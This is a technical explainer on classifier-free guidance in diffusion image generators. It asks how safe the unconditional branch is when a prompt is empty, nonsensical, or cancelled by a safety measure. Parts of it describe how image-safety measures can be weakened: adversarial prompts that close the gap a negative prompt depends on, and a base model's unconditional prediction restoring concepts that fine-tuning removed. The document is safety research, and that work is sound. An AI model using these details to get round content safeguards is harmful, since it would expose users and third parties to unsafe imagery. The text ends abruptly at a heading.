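# Safety of the Unconditional Branch in Guided Image Generators

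## How an image generator uses a prompt, and what it does without one

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many of the best-known generators, including Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL·E 2, are diffusion models, which are neural networks that start from random noise and gradually remove it until a picture remains. At each step, such a model usually makes one prediction that depends on the prompt and another, called the unconditional prediction, that does not. Developers introduced the unconditional prediction to make images follow their prompts more closely, but it can also generate images on its own. When the prompt is empty, it alone determines the output, which is a sample from what the model learned about its training data as a whole. A safety check that screens the prompt then has no text to check, but the model still produces an image.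 How much this matters depends on what the unconditional prediction is and where it comes from.

### From static to a picture

Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling pictures. They take an image from the training set, add Gaussian noise (an independent random number for every value in the image), and adjust the network until it can predict the noise they added. With x_0 for the clean image, ε for the noise and x_t for the mixture,

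x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t is close to 1 at the mildest noise level and close to 0 at the last level, T, where practically nothing of the image survives. The network receives x_t and t and outputs a guess at ε. The training penalty is the squared distance between the guess and the true noise.

Generating an image, called sampling, works in reverse. The program starts with pure random noise, x_T, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares to television static. The network estimates the noise in it. The program uses that estimate to predict the clean image, mixes a slightly smaller amount of noise back in, and repeats the process, typically tens to hundreds of times.

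It takes many steps because the first guess is hopeless. Static is compatible with nearly every image in the training set, so the best single guess at the clean picture is a blur, more or less the mean of them all. Then a faint light patch happens to form near the top. Pictures with a sky are now likelier than pictures without one, the next guess leans toward sky, and the picture gradually commits itself. (Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands at the end. Nothing below depends on that.)

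A network trained this way on cat photographs produces images of cats that never existed, but the user cannot choose which cat appears. To give the user control, developers train on images paired with captions and supply the caption as a further input. A text encoder, which is a language network, first turns the caption into vectors. In GLIDE, an early OpenAI model (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), the encoder has roughly 1.2 billion parameters and the visual part has 2.3 billion. The encoder splits the caption into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns one vector for each. The last vector serves as a summary of the whole caption. The full sequence goes into every attention layer of the denoising network, so different regions of the picture can draw on different words. The noise estimate now depends on the text as well as the noisy image.

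### Two predictions and the difference between them

Sampling with the prompted prediction alone works, but the images follow the prompt loosely and look worse than they could. The first remedy, classifier guidance, used a separate image classifier, trained on noisy pictures, to steer each step toward images that the classifier could label correctly. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) showed that the diffusion model could provide this guidance without the classifier.

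Ho and Salimans use one network for both the conditional and unconditional predictions. During training, they keep the image but, with a fixed probability, replace its condition with a null token, a placeholder for "no condition". The network therefore learns to denoise both with and without a condition. Their experiments used class labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and they tried discarding the label 10%, 20% and 50% of the time. The two lower rates did about equally well, and 50% did consistently worse. They concluded that the unconditional task needs only a small share of the network's capacity.

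The recipe has hardly changed since. After GLIDE's main training run, Nichol and colleagues trained it further with 20% of the captions replaced by an empty sequence, so the model learned to generate without a prompt in a separate, deliberate step. The system in *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) drops the text for 10% of training samples.

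Models differ in their null condition, the input that stands for "no prompt". In the class-label model that *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) covers, it is a special embedding learned in training. In other models, such as the one in *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026), it is the encoded empty string, so a user who types nothing supplies exactly the null condition. In a model with a special embedding, an empty prompt has the same effect only if the surrounding software substitutes that embedding instead of encoding an empty string.

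At every sampling step the program then does the following:

1. It runs the network on the current noisy image together with the prompt, which gives e_prompt.
2. It runs the network again on the same noisy image with the null condition, which gives e_null.
3. It combines the two and removes noise according to the result, e.

The combination is

e = e_null + s (e_prompt − e_null)

and s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt drops out. At s = 1 the two e_null terms cancel and the prompted prediction stands alone. Above 1 the formula overshoots: it takes whatever the prompt changed and exaggerates it. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) e_prompt − w e_null, and collecting terms gives s = 1 + w. Their w = 0 is therefore s = 1, ordinary prompted sampling, and not the case with no prompt. They tested w from 0 to 4, so the prompt-free end of the scale, w = −1, lies outside their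 experiments.

A real noise estimate has many thousands of components, but this example uses two. Suppose that at some step e_null = (1, 0) and e_prompt = (1, 2). The difference between them is (0, 2). At s = 7.5, close to a common setting for text prompts, the result is (1, 0) + 7.5 × (0, 2) = (1, 15). Guidance leaves the first component unchanged, since the two predictions agree there, and multiplies the prompt's contribution to the second by 7.5.

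If the prompt is empty and the null condition is the encoded empty string, both runs of the network receive identical inputs. Then e_prompt is also (1, 0), the difference is (0, 0), and the result is (1, 0) for any s, so the guidance setting has no effect. The calculation raises no error, and the sampler still produces a finished picture.

When a prompt has content, the exaggeration improves image quality but reduces variety. A standard measure is FID, the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, where lower means closer. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* reports that DiT-XL/2, a class-label model, has an FID of 9.62 without guidance and 2.27 at s = 1.5. Stronger guidance does not always improve FID. On small ImageNet pictures, Ho and Salimans got their best FID, 1.55, at s = 1.1, and about 26 at s = 5, where individual images were the most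 recognisable but the set had lost much of its diversity. Guidance has no such effect on an image from an empty prompt, whatever the scale.

### An average over everything in the training data

What does the unconditional prediction predict? The training procedure settles most of the answer. Because the program discards captions at random, without regard to what the image shows, the images that arrive with the null condition are a fair sample of the whole training set. The network learns to denoise that sample. Ho and Salimans state the corresponding identity:

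p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c)

Here p(x | c) is the distribution of images with caption c, and p(c) is the frequency of that caption. The left-hand side is the average of all the prompted distributions, each weighted by how common its kind of caption was in training. The unconditional distribution, meaning the images the model produces under the null condition and their probabilities, approximates this average.

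The same relation holds inside every step, with a twist. Under a squared-error penalty the best guess at the noise is the mean over all the images that could lie behind the current x_t. With the null condition that means all images under all captions, so

e_null(x_t) = Σ_c p(c | x_t) · e_c(x_t)

where e_c is the ideal prediction for caption c. *No Training, No Problem* (2024) proves the equivalent statement for the score, the gradient of the log-probability, which equals the noise prediction up to a scaling factor. The weights here are p(c | x_t), the probability of each caption given the half-formed picture, and they shift as sampling proceeds.

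In a toy training set, 99% of the images are captioned "a beach" and 1% "a burning house". In pure static, the captions' weights are 0.99 and 0.01, so the prediction is almost entirely beach. Random noise will sometimes contain a pattern that fits the burning house better. If the noisy image becomes 99 times likelier under that caption than under the other, the weights are equal, and past that point the burning house has the larger weight. The finished image is therefore either a beach or a burning house, never a blend of the two. An ideal model produces the burning house in about one run out of a hundred.

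Without a prompt, an image generator can produce any kind of image found in its training data, wanted or not. Each kind should appear in unconditional samples at roughly the share it had in the training images. The model has no blank or harmless default unless somebody builds one.

The averaging also explains what the subtraction in the guidance formula does. *No Training, No Problem* works through a case with two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud around its own centre. The guidance difference points from the unwanted class toward the wanted one. Its size is proportional to the probability that the current noisy image still belongs to the unwanted class, so the difference shrinks once the image clearly matches the prompt. Guidance moves the sample away from what is typical of the data as a whole, so it needs an estimate of what is typical.

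"Roughly that share" does hide a good deal, because the identity describes the data and a network only approximates it. The unconditional task is harder than any prompted one, since it covers every kind of image at once, and it gets a small part of the training. Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, put the usual drop rate at 5 to 20%. They sampled 5,000 images with no condition from each of six models and computed the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and finds many different things in them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.1 and version 2.1 scored 12.6. Models that other developers had fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion for narrower tasks did worse: 5.9 for the image editor InstructPix2Pix and 2.7 for Versatile Diffusion, which produces variations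 on a picture. (The ordering is not perfectly clean. Zero-1-to-3, a fine-tuned model that renders new views of an object, scored 9.1, about level with the base model PixArt-α at 9.2.)

The large base models do produce plausible pictures without a prompt. But the Inception score does not compare the samples with the training set, so these figures don't show whether different kinds of picture appear in the right proportions.

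A second experiment by Phunyaphibarn and colleagues shows how much the unconditional prediction matters even when there is a condition. They kept a fine-tuned model's conditional prediction but took e_null from a different network. For Zero-1-to-3, using e_null from Stable Diffusion 2.1 cut the perceptual error of the new views from 0.182 to 0.158 without retraining. The unconditional branch contributes to every guided image, and whoever runs the model can replace it.

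### Negative prompts and other variations

Users have been replacing it for years, in a simpler way. A negative prompt is a text that describes what to avoid, and the software puts its prediction where e_null stood:

e = e_neg + s (e_prompt − e_neg)

Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, count negative prompting among the most widely used ways of steering a model away from unwanted content. With e_neg = (2, 0) and the earlier e_prompt = (1, 2), the result at s = 7.5 is (−5.5, 15). The first component, which guidance had left at 1, is now −5.5, much further from the 2 that the unwanted text would have produced. The method fails when the two predictions are nearly the same, which Jain and colleagues call guidance collapse.

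Running the network twice per step doubles the computation, and some models need only one run. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, trained a student network to reproduce the combined output of both predictions in a single run. The student takes the text and the guidance strength as inputs, and is trained on strengths drawn at random from a chosen range. A second stage repeatedly halves the number of sampling steps, reaching one to four for Stable Diffusion. FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, also takes guidance as a learned input and has no explicit unconditional branch, according to *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025).

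A guidance-distilled model makes no separate run with the null condition, but it still accepts an empty prompt. Meng and colleagues' student model learns to match a guided combination of the teacher's conditional and unconditional predictions. When the condition is null, those two predictions are identical, so the target is the teacher's unconditional prediction at every guidance strength. A student that matches this target well should therefore produce something close to an unconditional sample. How close a particular product comes probably depends on whether its distillation included empty captions.

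The same guidance formula also applies to models that don't predict noise. Flow-matching models predict a velocity, the direction in which the noisy image should move, and *VSF* (2025) gives the guidance rule for them with velocities in place of noise estimates. Autoregressive generators build an image from discrete tokens instead of denoising, and the next-scale variety starts from a single token and predicts finer and finer grids. For these models, *ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies guidance to the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each token. The guided scores are again the unconditional scores plus a multiple of the difference between the prompted and unconditional scores, so when the two are equal, the result is the unconditional scores.

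### Where a safety measure can act

Developers can intervene at five points between the training set and the finished picture. The first is dataset curation, which removes or reweights images before training and so changes the average that the unconditional prediction approximates. Jain and colleagues point out that retraining on a cleaned dataset is often impractical at current scale. The second is concept erasure, which changes the trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, either by further training or by computing the new weights directly. In the two-component example, both measures can in principle change the numbers (1, 0) themselves.

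The other three act on a single request. Before the model makes any noise estimate, a prompt classifier uses the prompt's text or embedding to decide whether to allow, block or alter the request. During sampling, the operator can change the predictions or the rule that combines them, for example with a negative prompt, without changing the weights. After sampling, an output filter inspects the finished image, which it can do without a prompt.

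## Empty, meaningless and cancelled prompts

A prompt can fail to steer an image because the user types nothing or something the model cannot interpret, because a setting switches the prompt off, or because a safety measure removes its content before it has any effect. These cases look alike from the outside because each produces an image that nobody described, but they don't all sample from the unconditional distribution.

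### When a prompt counts as degenerate

A prompt is degenerate if it leaves the prompted prediction equal or close to the unconditional one. Both predictions depend on the noisy image, so the comparison has to cover the whole run. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, average the gap over all T sampling steps:

d = (1/T) Σ_t ‖e_prompt(x_t) − e_null(x_t)‖

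The double bars denote a vector's length. Wen and colleagues looked for prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training picture, and d is unusually large for those prompts. By contrast, a prompt is exactly degenerate if d is 0 in every run, and nearly degenerate if d is small.

An identity that Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, use for a safety method connects this gap to the pictures themselves:

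KL( p(x | prompt) ‖ p(x) ) = E[ κ_t ‖e_prompt(x_t) − e_null(x_t)‖² ]

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if the two are the same. On the right, κ_t is a positive weight for each noise level, and E averages over noise levels and noisy versions of pictures that the prompt produces. If the gap is zero throughout, the prompted pictures come from exactly the unconditional distribution, and if it is small, they come from a distribution close to it.

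That holds at s = 1, where only the prompted prediction is used. At larger scales, a nearly empty prompt is not equivalent to an empty one, because guidance amplifies the difference between their predictions. For example, with e_null = (1, 0) and e_prompt = (1, 0.1), a scale of 7.5 gives (1, 0.75). The difference from e_null grows from 0.1 to 0.75, and its square, which the identity sums, becomes about 56 times as large.

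### Typing nothing

*DiG-IN* (2023) describes the encoded empty string as the standard null condition. With this choice, an empty prompt makes the conditional and unconditional predictions identical, so the output is exactly unconditional.

Some software breaks this equality. MMagic's *stable diffusion xl*, part of an open-source toolkit, documents code for Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. By default, the code sets the embedding on the negative side of the guidance formula to all zeros. If an empty prompt still goes through the text encoder, the two runs of the network receive different inputs. Guidance multiplies any resulting difference between their results, so the output is only nearly unconditional.

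A negative prompt makes a bigger difference. Suppose an operator adds one to every request, with e_neg = (2, 0), and the user types nothing, so e_prompt = e_null = (1, 0). At s = 7.5 the result is (2, 0) + 7.5 × (−1, 0) = (−5.5, 0). The empty prompt still adds no condition, but the sampler now pushes away from the negative prompt at every step, so the picture is not an unconditional sample.

### Setting the guidance scale to zero

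At s = 0 the output is exactly unconditional, however detailed the prompt, and *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) gives the same rule.

Setting the guidance scale to zero in a program may turn guidance off while keeping the prompt. The official example in Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion XL Turbo*, a guide to a fast version of the model, asks for a wizard cat with the scale at 0.0, and the prompt is meant to work. RBLN's *sdxl turbo*, a guide for another company's hardware, explains that the model runs without classifier-free guidance and that users specify this with 0.0. The program then skips the subtraction and uses only the prompted prediction, which is equivalent to s = 1 in the formula. Someone auditing a service for prompt-free sampling therefore has to check how the code handles a zero.

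### Nonsense

Nonsense text is the hard case because it is unclear whether the picture it produces is an unconditional sample. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a random string still yields a coherent picture.

Bayes' theorem gives a reason to expect a meaningless prompt to produce a score close to the unconditional one. The prompted score equals the unconditional score plus the gradient of log p(c | x_t), the log-probability of the caption given the noisy image. If the caption is independent of the image, this probability is the same for every image, so the gradient is zero and the two scores are equal. *No Training, No Problem* bases a sampling method on this argument, replacing e_null with a random condition. On Stable Diffusion, the method reached an FID of 20.05, compared with 20.13 for the ordinary null condition.

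That result supports the theory, but it doesn't settle what happens when one user enters one string. *No Training, No Problem* acknowledges that the two predictions need not match exactly, because the network never trained on captions unrelated to their pictures. FID also compares sets of images. If different random conditions shift the output in different directions, the shifts can average out over the set, whereas a single string may shift the picture the same way at every step.

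Guidance can turn a slight tilt into a substantial one. Ho and Salimans describe the target of guidance as the unconditional distribution multiplied by p(c | x) raised to a power, which in the notation used here is s. Take the toy training set again, with 99% beaches and 1% burning houses, and a meaningless string that the model associates 1.3 times as strongly with burning houses as with beaches. At s = 1 the house appears in 1.3% of pictures. At s = 7.5 the factor of 1.3 becomes 1.3^7.5, or about 7.2, and the house appears in nearly 7%. (Real guided sampling follows this target only roughly.)

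Some strings that look like gibberish to a reader strongly affect what the model generates. *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022) reports that one invented two-word phrase tended to produce images of birds and that a longer one sometimes produced bugs. The phrases also worked inside ordinary sentences, such as a request for a cartoon.

The largest body of evidence on unfamiliar words comes from Midjourney, a commercial generator. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) tried 130 prompts that were probably unfamiliar to the model, including misspelt words, invented names and words in Finnish and Tagalog. They sorted the 520 resulting pictures by eye and found ten motifs that recurred under unrelated prompts, such as a woman with a bird in place of a hat. They call these default images.

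All 520 pictures used the same seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, and a different seed produced different motifs with some overlap. This part of the finding fits a nearly unconditional prediction quite well. Wen and colleagues note that different prompts with the same starting noise often give similar layouts and colours, and suggest that the text has only a weak influence in such cases. If the text had no influence, the same noise would give the same picture.

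Simonen and colleagues searched 757,728 pictures that Midjourney users had made from short prompts, mostly with random seeds. Just under 5% fell into clusters of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts, and portraits and intricate cityscapes recurred. Shared seeds can't explain this, since most were random. Unconditional samples should be about as varied as the training data, so the recurring motifs seem more likely to come from a weak bias that many unknown words share and that guidance amplifies. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) describes a similar effect for ordinary prompts in FLUX models, whose outputs gathered around a prototype as the guidance scale rose from 1 to 12, though some variety remained. However, Midjourney is closed, so outsiders can't measure the gap between its conditional and unconditional predictions or rule out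 that its unconditional distribution is itself narrow.

Nonsense text therefore gives a nearly unconditional picture only in some cases, and only the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions can identify them. An operator who uses ordinary guidance can compute this gap with almost no extra computation, since the sampler already makes both predictions. Published figures are scarce. Wen and colleagues included random strings among their 2,000 comparison prompts, but they report the results together with those for real captions. These cases involve prompts that are entirely nonsense, but when a nonsense word appears in an otherwise clear prompt, Simonen and colleagues found that the familiar words usually dominate.

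### A picture but no words

Image editing, inpainting (filling in a masked part of a picture) and image-to-video generation all take a picture as input, which still steers the result when the text prompt is empty. *Motion-Conditioned Image Animation for Video Editing* (2023) describes a common design in which the program attaches the picture's features to the noisy image at every step, so the network receives both for each prediction.

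Guidance often removes only the text. *Learning 3D Photography Videos via Self-supervised Diffusion on Single Images* (2023) presents a system that turns a photograph into a moving view of the scene, and keeps the picture and its mask on both sides of the subtraction:

e = e(picture, no text) + s [ e(picture, prompt) − e(picture, no text) ]

With an empty prompt, the bracket is zero and only e(picture, no text) remains. The output is still conditioned on the picture, so it is a sample from p(x | picture), which can be very far from the unconditional distribution p(x). For example, if the picture is a kitchen with a hole where the table stood, the model fills the hole with something that belongs in a kitchen.

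A model can also be trained to work without the input picture. *DreamVideo* (2023), an image-to-video system, was trained with the text blanked in 10% of cases and the picture replaced with plain white in 10%. Sampling from such a model's unconditional distribution means omitting both the text and the picture. If the two were dropped independently in training, only 1% of the cases had neither.

In image-to-image generation, the program adds noise to the user's picture and starts sampling from there instead of from pure noise. With an empty prompt, every step uses e_null exactly, but the starting point contains a faint version of the picture, so the weights p(c | x_t) are higher for captions that suit it. The more noise the program adds, the less of the picture survives and the closer the output comes to an ordinary unconditional sample.

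For the purposes of a safety check, all these requests have content, but it is outside the text. Lu and colleagues found that a surrounding picture can be enough to make a model generate a subject that developers had erased from it.

### Prompts that a safety measure cancels

A service that rejects a prompt can return an error. It could also replace the prompt with an empty string and run the model, which may seem gentler. The user then gets an exact or nearly exact unconditional sample, as if they had typed nothing.

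Other measures weaken a prompt without deleting it. To stop Stable Diffusion from reproducing training pictures, Wen and colleagues adjust the prompt's embedding until the gap between the prompted and unconditional predictions at the first step falls to a chosen target. A gap of zero would mean the prompt had no effect at that step, and they deliberately stop before reaching it. They tried targets from 1 to 5, and lower targets suppressed copying better but produced pictures that matched their prompts less well.

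Concept erasure can have a similar effect by changing the model's weights. Lu and colleagues tracked what several methods generated in place of an erased concept as the erasure grew stronger. Two versions of ESD, which fine-tunes the model to steer away from the concept, produced varied replacements, and they conclude that this kind of erasure maps the concept to unconditional generation. Two methods that directly reduce the likelihood of the concept more often converged on one consistent substitute. If they are right about ESD, a clear prompt can become nearly degenerate because the weights no longer respond to it. The evidence is indirect because they compared finished images and did not measure the gap between the conditional and unconditional predictions.

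### Guidance collapse

Cancellation can also happen during sampling, when the prompt and a negative prompt lead to nearly the same prediction. Jain and colleagues define the alignment gap at a given step as

δ = ‖e_prompt − e_neg‖

and prove what happens as it closes. Their Proposition 1 concerns the standard rule, e = e_neg + s (e_prompt − e_neg). Subtract e_neg from both sides, take lengths, and use the fact that s is positive:

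‖e − e_neg‖ = s ‖e_prompt − e_neg‖ = s δ

The left-hand side is the distance that guidance puts between the result and the unwanted concept, and it shrinks in proportion to δ. At δ = 0 the result equals e_neg, so the sampler follows the prediction for the concept the operator wanted to avoid.

Corollary 1 concerns a different rule, e = e_null + s (e_prompt − e_neg), which keeps the same difference but adds it to the unconditional prediction. Subtracting e_null and taking lengths gives

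‖e − e_null‖ = s ‖e_prompt − e_neg‖ = s δ

The guidance term vanishes at the same rate, but now the result slides toward e_null.

Suppose e_null = (1, 0), e_neg = (2, 0) and e_prompt = (2, 0.1), so the gap between e_prompt and e_neg is 0.1. At s = 7.5, the standard rule, which adds the scaled difference to e_neg, gives (2, 0.75). The other rule, which adds it to e_null, gives (1, 0.75). If e_prompt equals e_neg, the rules give (2, 0) and (1, 0).

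Because the algebra doesn't show that real prompts close the gap, Jain and colleagues measured it at each sampling step for benign and adversarial prompts. The adversarial prompts came from a public benchmark, and people had designed them to produce nudity despite suppression. The gap was smaller for the adversarial prompts throughout sampling. It fell below 1.0 with probability 0.39 for adversarial prompts and 0.10 for benign ones.

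A gap of 1.0 is small in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the main model in their experiments, where a noise vector has 16,384 components and a typical length of about 128. Still, 61% of the adversarial measurements were at or above 1.0, and guidance at 7.5 turns a gap of 1.0 into a push of 7.5. The measurements are therefore much stronger evidence that negative prompts weaken than that they fail completely. Small gaps are also expected for any prompt that produces the unwanted concept, since its effect should resemble that of the negative prompt. The flaw seems to lie in the standard rule itself, which pushes least when the prompt is closest to what the operator wants to avoid.

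The gap between the prompted and negative predictions is different from the one that makes a prompt degenerate, and it can remain large even when the prompt is empty. Sampling ends up at the unconditional prediction both when this gap closes and when a prompt is degenerate. TraSCE, the method that Jain and colleagues built on the corollary, shrinks the gap further when it is already small, so that a suspicious prompt loses its influence and e_null takes over.

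Jain and colleagues call this fallback "neutral" and "conservative". It is independent of the prompt, because e_null never receives it, but its neutrality is an assumption. Their benchmarks score TraSCE's output as a whole and don't test what the model generates from e_null alone. The training images can include harmful ones, so whether the unconditional distribution is a safe fallback depends on what real models produce when they sample from it.

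## What the unconditional distribution contains

Generating several thousand images under the null condition and counting those that detectors flag for nudity, violence and other harms would be a simple way to measure how often a model produces something harmful without a prompt. Nobody seems to have published such a count for Stable Diffusion, FLUX or any later text-to-image model. Indirect evidence suggests a rate of a few per cent or less for models trained on lightly filtered web images, but the true rate could easily be ten times lower.

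### The nearest measurements

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) came closest in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same text-to-image model on seven image collections, of which between 0% and 9.6% of the images were unsafe. An image counted as unsafe if LlavaGuard, an image classifier, flagged it under one of nine headings, including nudity, violence and self-harm. Each trained model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. Between 18.3% and 29.2% of the images from the prompts meant to elicit unsafe content were unsafe, depending on the training set. For harmless prompts, the figure was 0.5% to 1.5% and bore no relation to the training set. Friedrich and colleagues attributed it to classifier noise.

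It is tempting to take that 1% as the rate for an empty prompt, which is harmless too. But a harmless prompt confines the model to harmless subjects, and the null condition doesn't. If r_c is the share of harmful images among those with caption c, the averaging identity for the unconditional distribution gives its overall harm rate:

r = Σ_c p(c) · r_c

A harmless prompt selects a single caption whose r_c is close to zero, whereas an empty prompt uses the whole sum, including the captions that accompany harmful pictures. An ideal model trained on the 9.6% collection would therefore produce about 96 unsafe images in 1,000 unconditional draws. The real model produced 5 with harmless prompts. Friedrich and colleagues have released their models to researchers, who could sample them without a prompt and compare the unsafe share with the known share in the training data, provided that training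 included a null condition, as is usual.

An older experiment comes closer to an average over all subjects. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) describes a collection of pictures made from single terms, such as "soccer ball", and reports that the model's built-in safety filter blacked out 4,620 of them, or 1.76%, which implies a total of about 262,000. However, the weights in this average come from a list of terms rather than from the frequency of training captions. Some of the terms were sexual, and the filter also blocked harmless pictures and ignored violent ones. The 1.76% is therefore only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

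Some researchers have counted unwanted content from models that take no prompt, but the content was not harmful. *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback* (Yoon, Myoung and colleagues, 2023) used a model trained on photographs of churches, and 11.4% of its pictures carried stock-photo watermarks. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety method that can work without text, but tests it against nudity only with prompts. Its unconditional experiment used a model of faces, and without the safety method a classifier labelled 64.0% of the faces female. Checking whether either model kept the proportions of its training data would require the same count for the training photographs.

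### What the training images contain

If a model matched its data perfectly, r would be the harmful share of the training images. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, which contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs from the web. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) report that they flagged 3% of the images as pornographic or sexualised. They tagged these images instead of removing them and let each user decide whether to train on them.

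*LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), an announcement of the same dataset, gives separate shares of 2.9% for pairs with English text, 3.3% for those in other languages and 3% for those in no identifiable language. In the English part, that is about 67 million images. Beaumont cautions that the true share may be lower, and false alarms could well account for part of the total when so few images are really unsafe. But the 3% leaves out violence, hate and other harms, for which Schuhmann and colleagues used a separate detector.

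Newer datasets start from similar material. Safety filters removed 2.1% of the pool for *MONET* (2026), an open text-to-image dataset, leaving 118.6 million images. Friedrich and colleagues then ran four safety classifiers on 1.5 million real photographs from MONET. The classifiers flagged 0.94%, 1.07%, 1.18% and 3.38% of the photographs, and 6.1% were flagged by at least one. None of these photographs scored above 0.5 on MONET's own detectors. So a dataset that is clean by one definition can still be several per cent unsafe by another, and the same will be true of images from a model trained on it.

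A single percentage also combines very different harms. After an outside audit found links to suspected child sexual abuse material in its dataset, LAION (2024) released a new version without the known links. Such images could be a tiny fraction of the 3% and still matter more than all the rest.

### Why the output may not match the data

The null condition gets little training. If training drops 10% of captions and 3% of the images are unsafe, only 0.3% of training samples combine an unsafe image with the null condition. It is unclear whether this makes harmful output rarer. A poorly trained network may produce blurs in which nothing harmful is recognisable. After 12,500 training steps, Friedrich and colleagues' models produced only noise, which the classifier never flagged. But at 25,000 steps, it flagged 29% to 34% of the pictures from models that had seen no unsafe images, and by 100,000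 steps the rate had fallen to about 16%. Most of the prompts were adversarial, so these figures can't be used to estimate the rate for empty prompts. The fall suggests, though, that a half-trained model can score worse than a finished one, perhaps because malformed pictures trigger the classifier.

Fine-tuning can degrade the unconditional prediction further. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues attribute this partly to limited data and repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Versatile Diffusion, which had the lowest Inception score, went through three rounds, starting from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Such damage could accidentally make a model safer, because an image with no recognizable subject is unlikely to be obscene.

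Fine-tuning that improves a model may also make its output less safe. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive images that four classifiers all judged safe. The model's unsafe rate on the mostly adversarial test prompts rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model had become more capable and realistic in general, including at depicting things the new images never showed. Nobody has repeated the test with the null condition, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

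### Borrowing another model's unconditional prediction

Phunyaphibarn and colleagues improved Zero-1-to-3 by replacing e_null in the guidance formula with a base model's prediction:

e = e_base + s (e_tuned − e_base)

Here e_tuned is the fine-tuned model's conditional prediction and e_base is the base model's prediction under the null condition. Both models receive the same noisy image at every step, so the computer has to hold both in memory.

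Taking the unconditional prediction from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered Versatile Diffusion's FID from 8.38 to 6.68. Taking it from PixArt-α lowered the FID slightly further, to 6.29, even though PixArt-α has a different architecture and Versatile Diffusion wasn't derived from it. The researchers also fine-tuned DiT, a class-label model, on three datasets. Using the original model's unconditional prediction lowered the FID from 17.12 to 14.51 for scenes and from 18.31 to 17.67 for food. It made practically no difference on Caltech101 (24.05 before and 24.15 after), which is less than a tenth the size of the other two datasets. The researchers think the model had enough time to learn the unconditional task on so few images. The method also helps less with ControlNet and similar adapters, which do less damage to the unconditional prediction.

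These experiments measure image quality and how well the output fits its condition, so the consequence for safety is an inference. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to stop producing nudity, and someone else uses the original model's unconditional prediction to get better images. At s = 0 the output comes entirely from the original model, so whatever fine-tuning removed is back. The same could happen when TraSCE falls back on the unconditional prediction.

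At ordinary guidance scales the standard rule behaves differently, as rearranging the formula shows:

e = s · e_tuned − (s − 1) · e_base

When s is above 1, the base prediction has a negative weight, so guidance pushes away from whatever the base model favours more than the fine-tuned one does, which should include the nudity. An empty prompt no longer gives an unconditional sample from either model. For example, with e_base = (1, 0) and e_tuned = (1, 0.2), a scale of 7.5 gives (1, 1.5), which is beyond both predictions. Borrowing the base prediction therefore seems most dangerous where the sampler uses it on its own, and an operator who adopts borrowing would have to test that case.

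### Copies of training pictures

An unconditional sample can also do harm by copying a training photograph, such as a portrait of a private person. Nudity detectors would not flag the portrait, and only a comparison with the training set would reveal that it is a copy.

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for such copies in models without prompts. As summarised in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), they trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs. They generated about 1.05 million images and compared them with the training set, using a distance calibrated to separate copies from lookalikes. They recovered 1,280 different training images, which is 2.6% of the photographs and at least one copy for every 820 images generated.

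*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023), by contrast, reports that an unconditional model trained on all 50,000 photographs copied none of them, by the paper's measure. When each photograph had a unique label, which acts like a prompt that fits only one picture, more than 65% of the model's outputs were copies. The two results may be compatible. Carlini and colleagues trained each model on half as many photographs, and copying generally increases as the training set shrinks. They also searched a very large number of samples, and a rate near one in a thousand is easy to miss in a small batch.

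Both results suggest that copying is much easier when the condition singles out the picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) offers an explanation for text-to-image models. Early in sampling, the prompted prediction already resembles the memorised picture, while the unconditional prediction stays close to the average of the data. Guidance multiplies the difference between them, which pushes the image toward the memorised picture. With an empty prompt, the two predictions are the same, so guidance has no such effect.

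The size of web datasets also makes copying less likely. If a picture appears 1,000 times among 2.3 billion, an ideal model sampled without a prompt would produce it about once in 2.3 million images. The CIFAR-10 rate doesn't apply to Stable Diffusion, and for a large model the privacy risk of an empty prompt is probably well below the risk of nudity.

### One in a thousand

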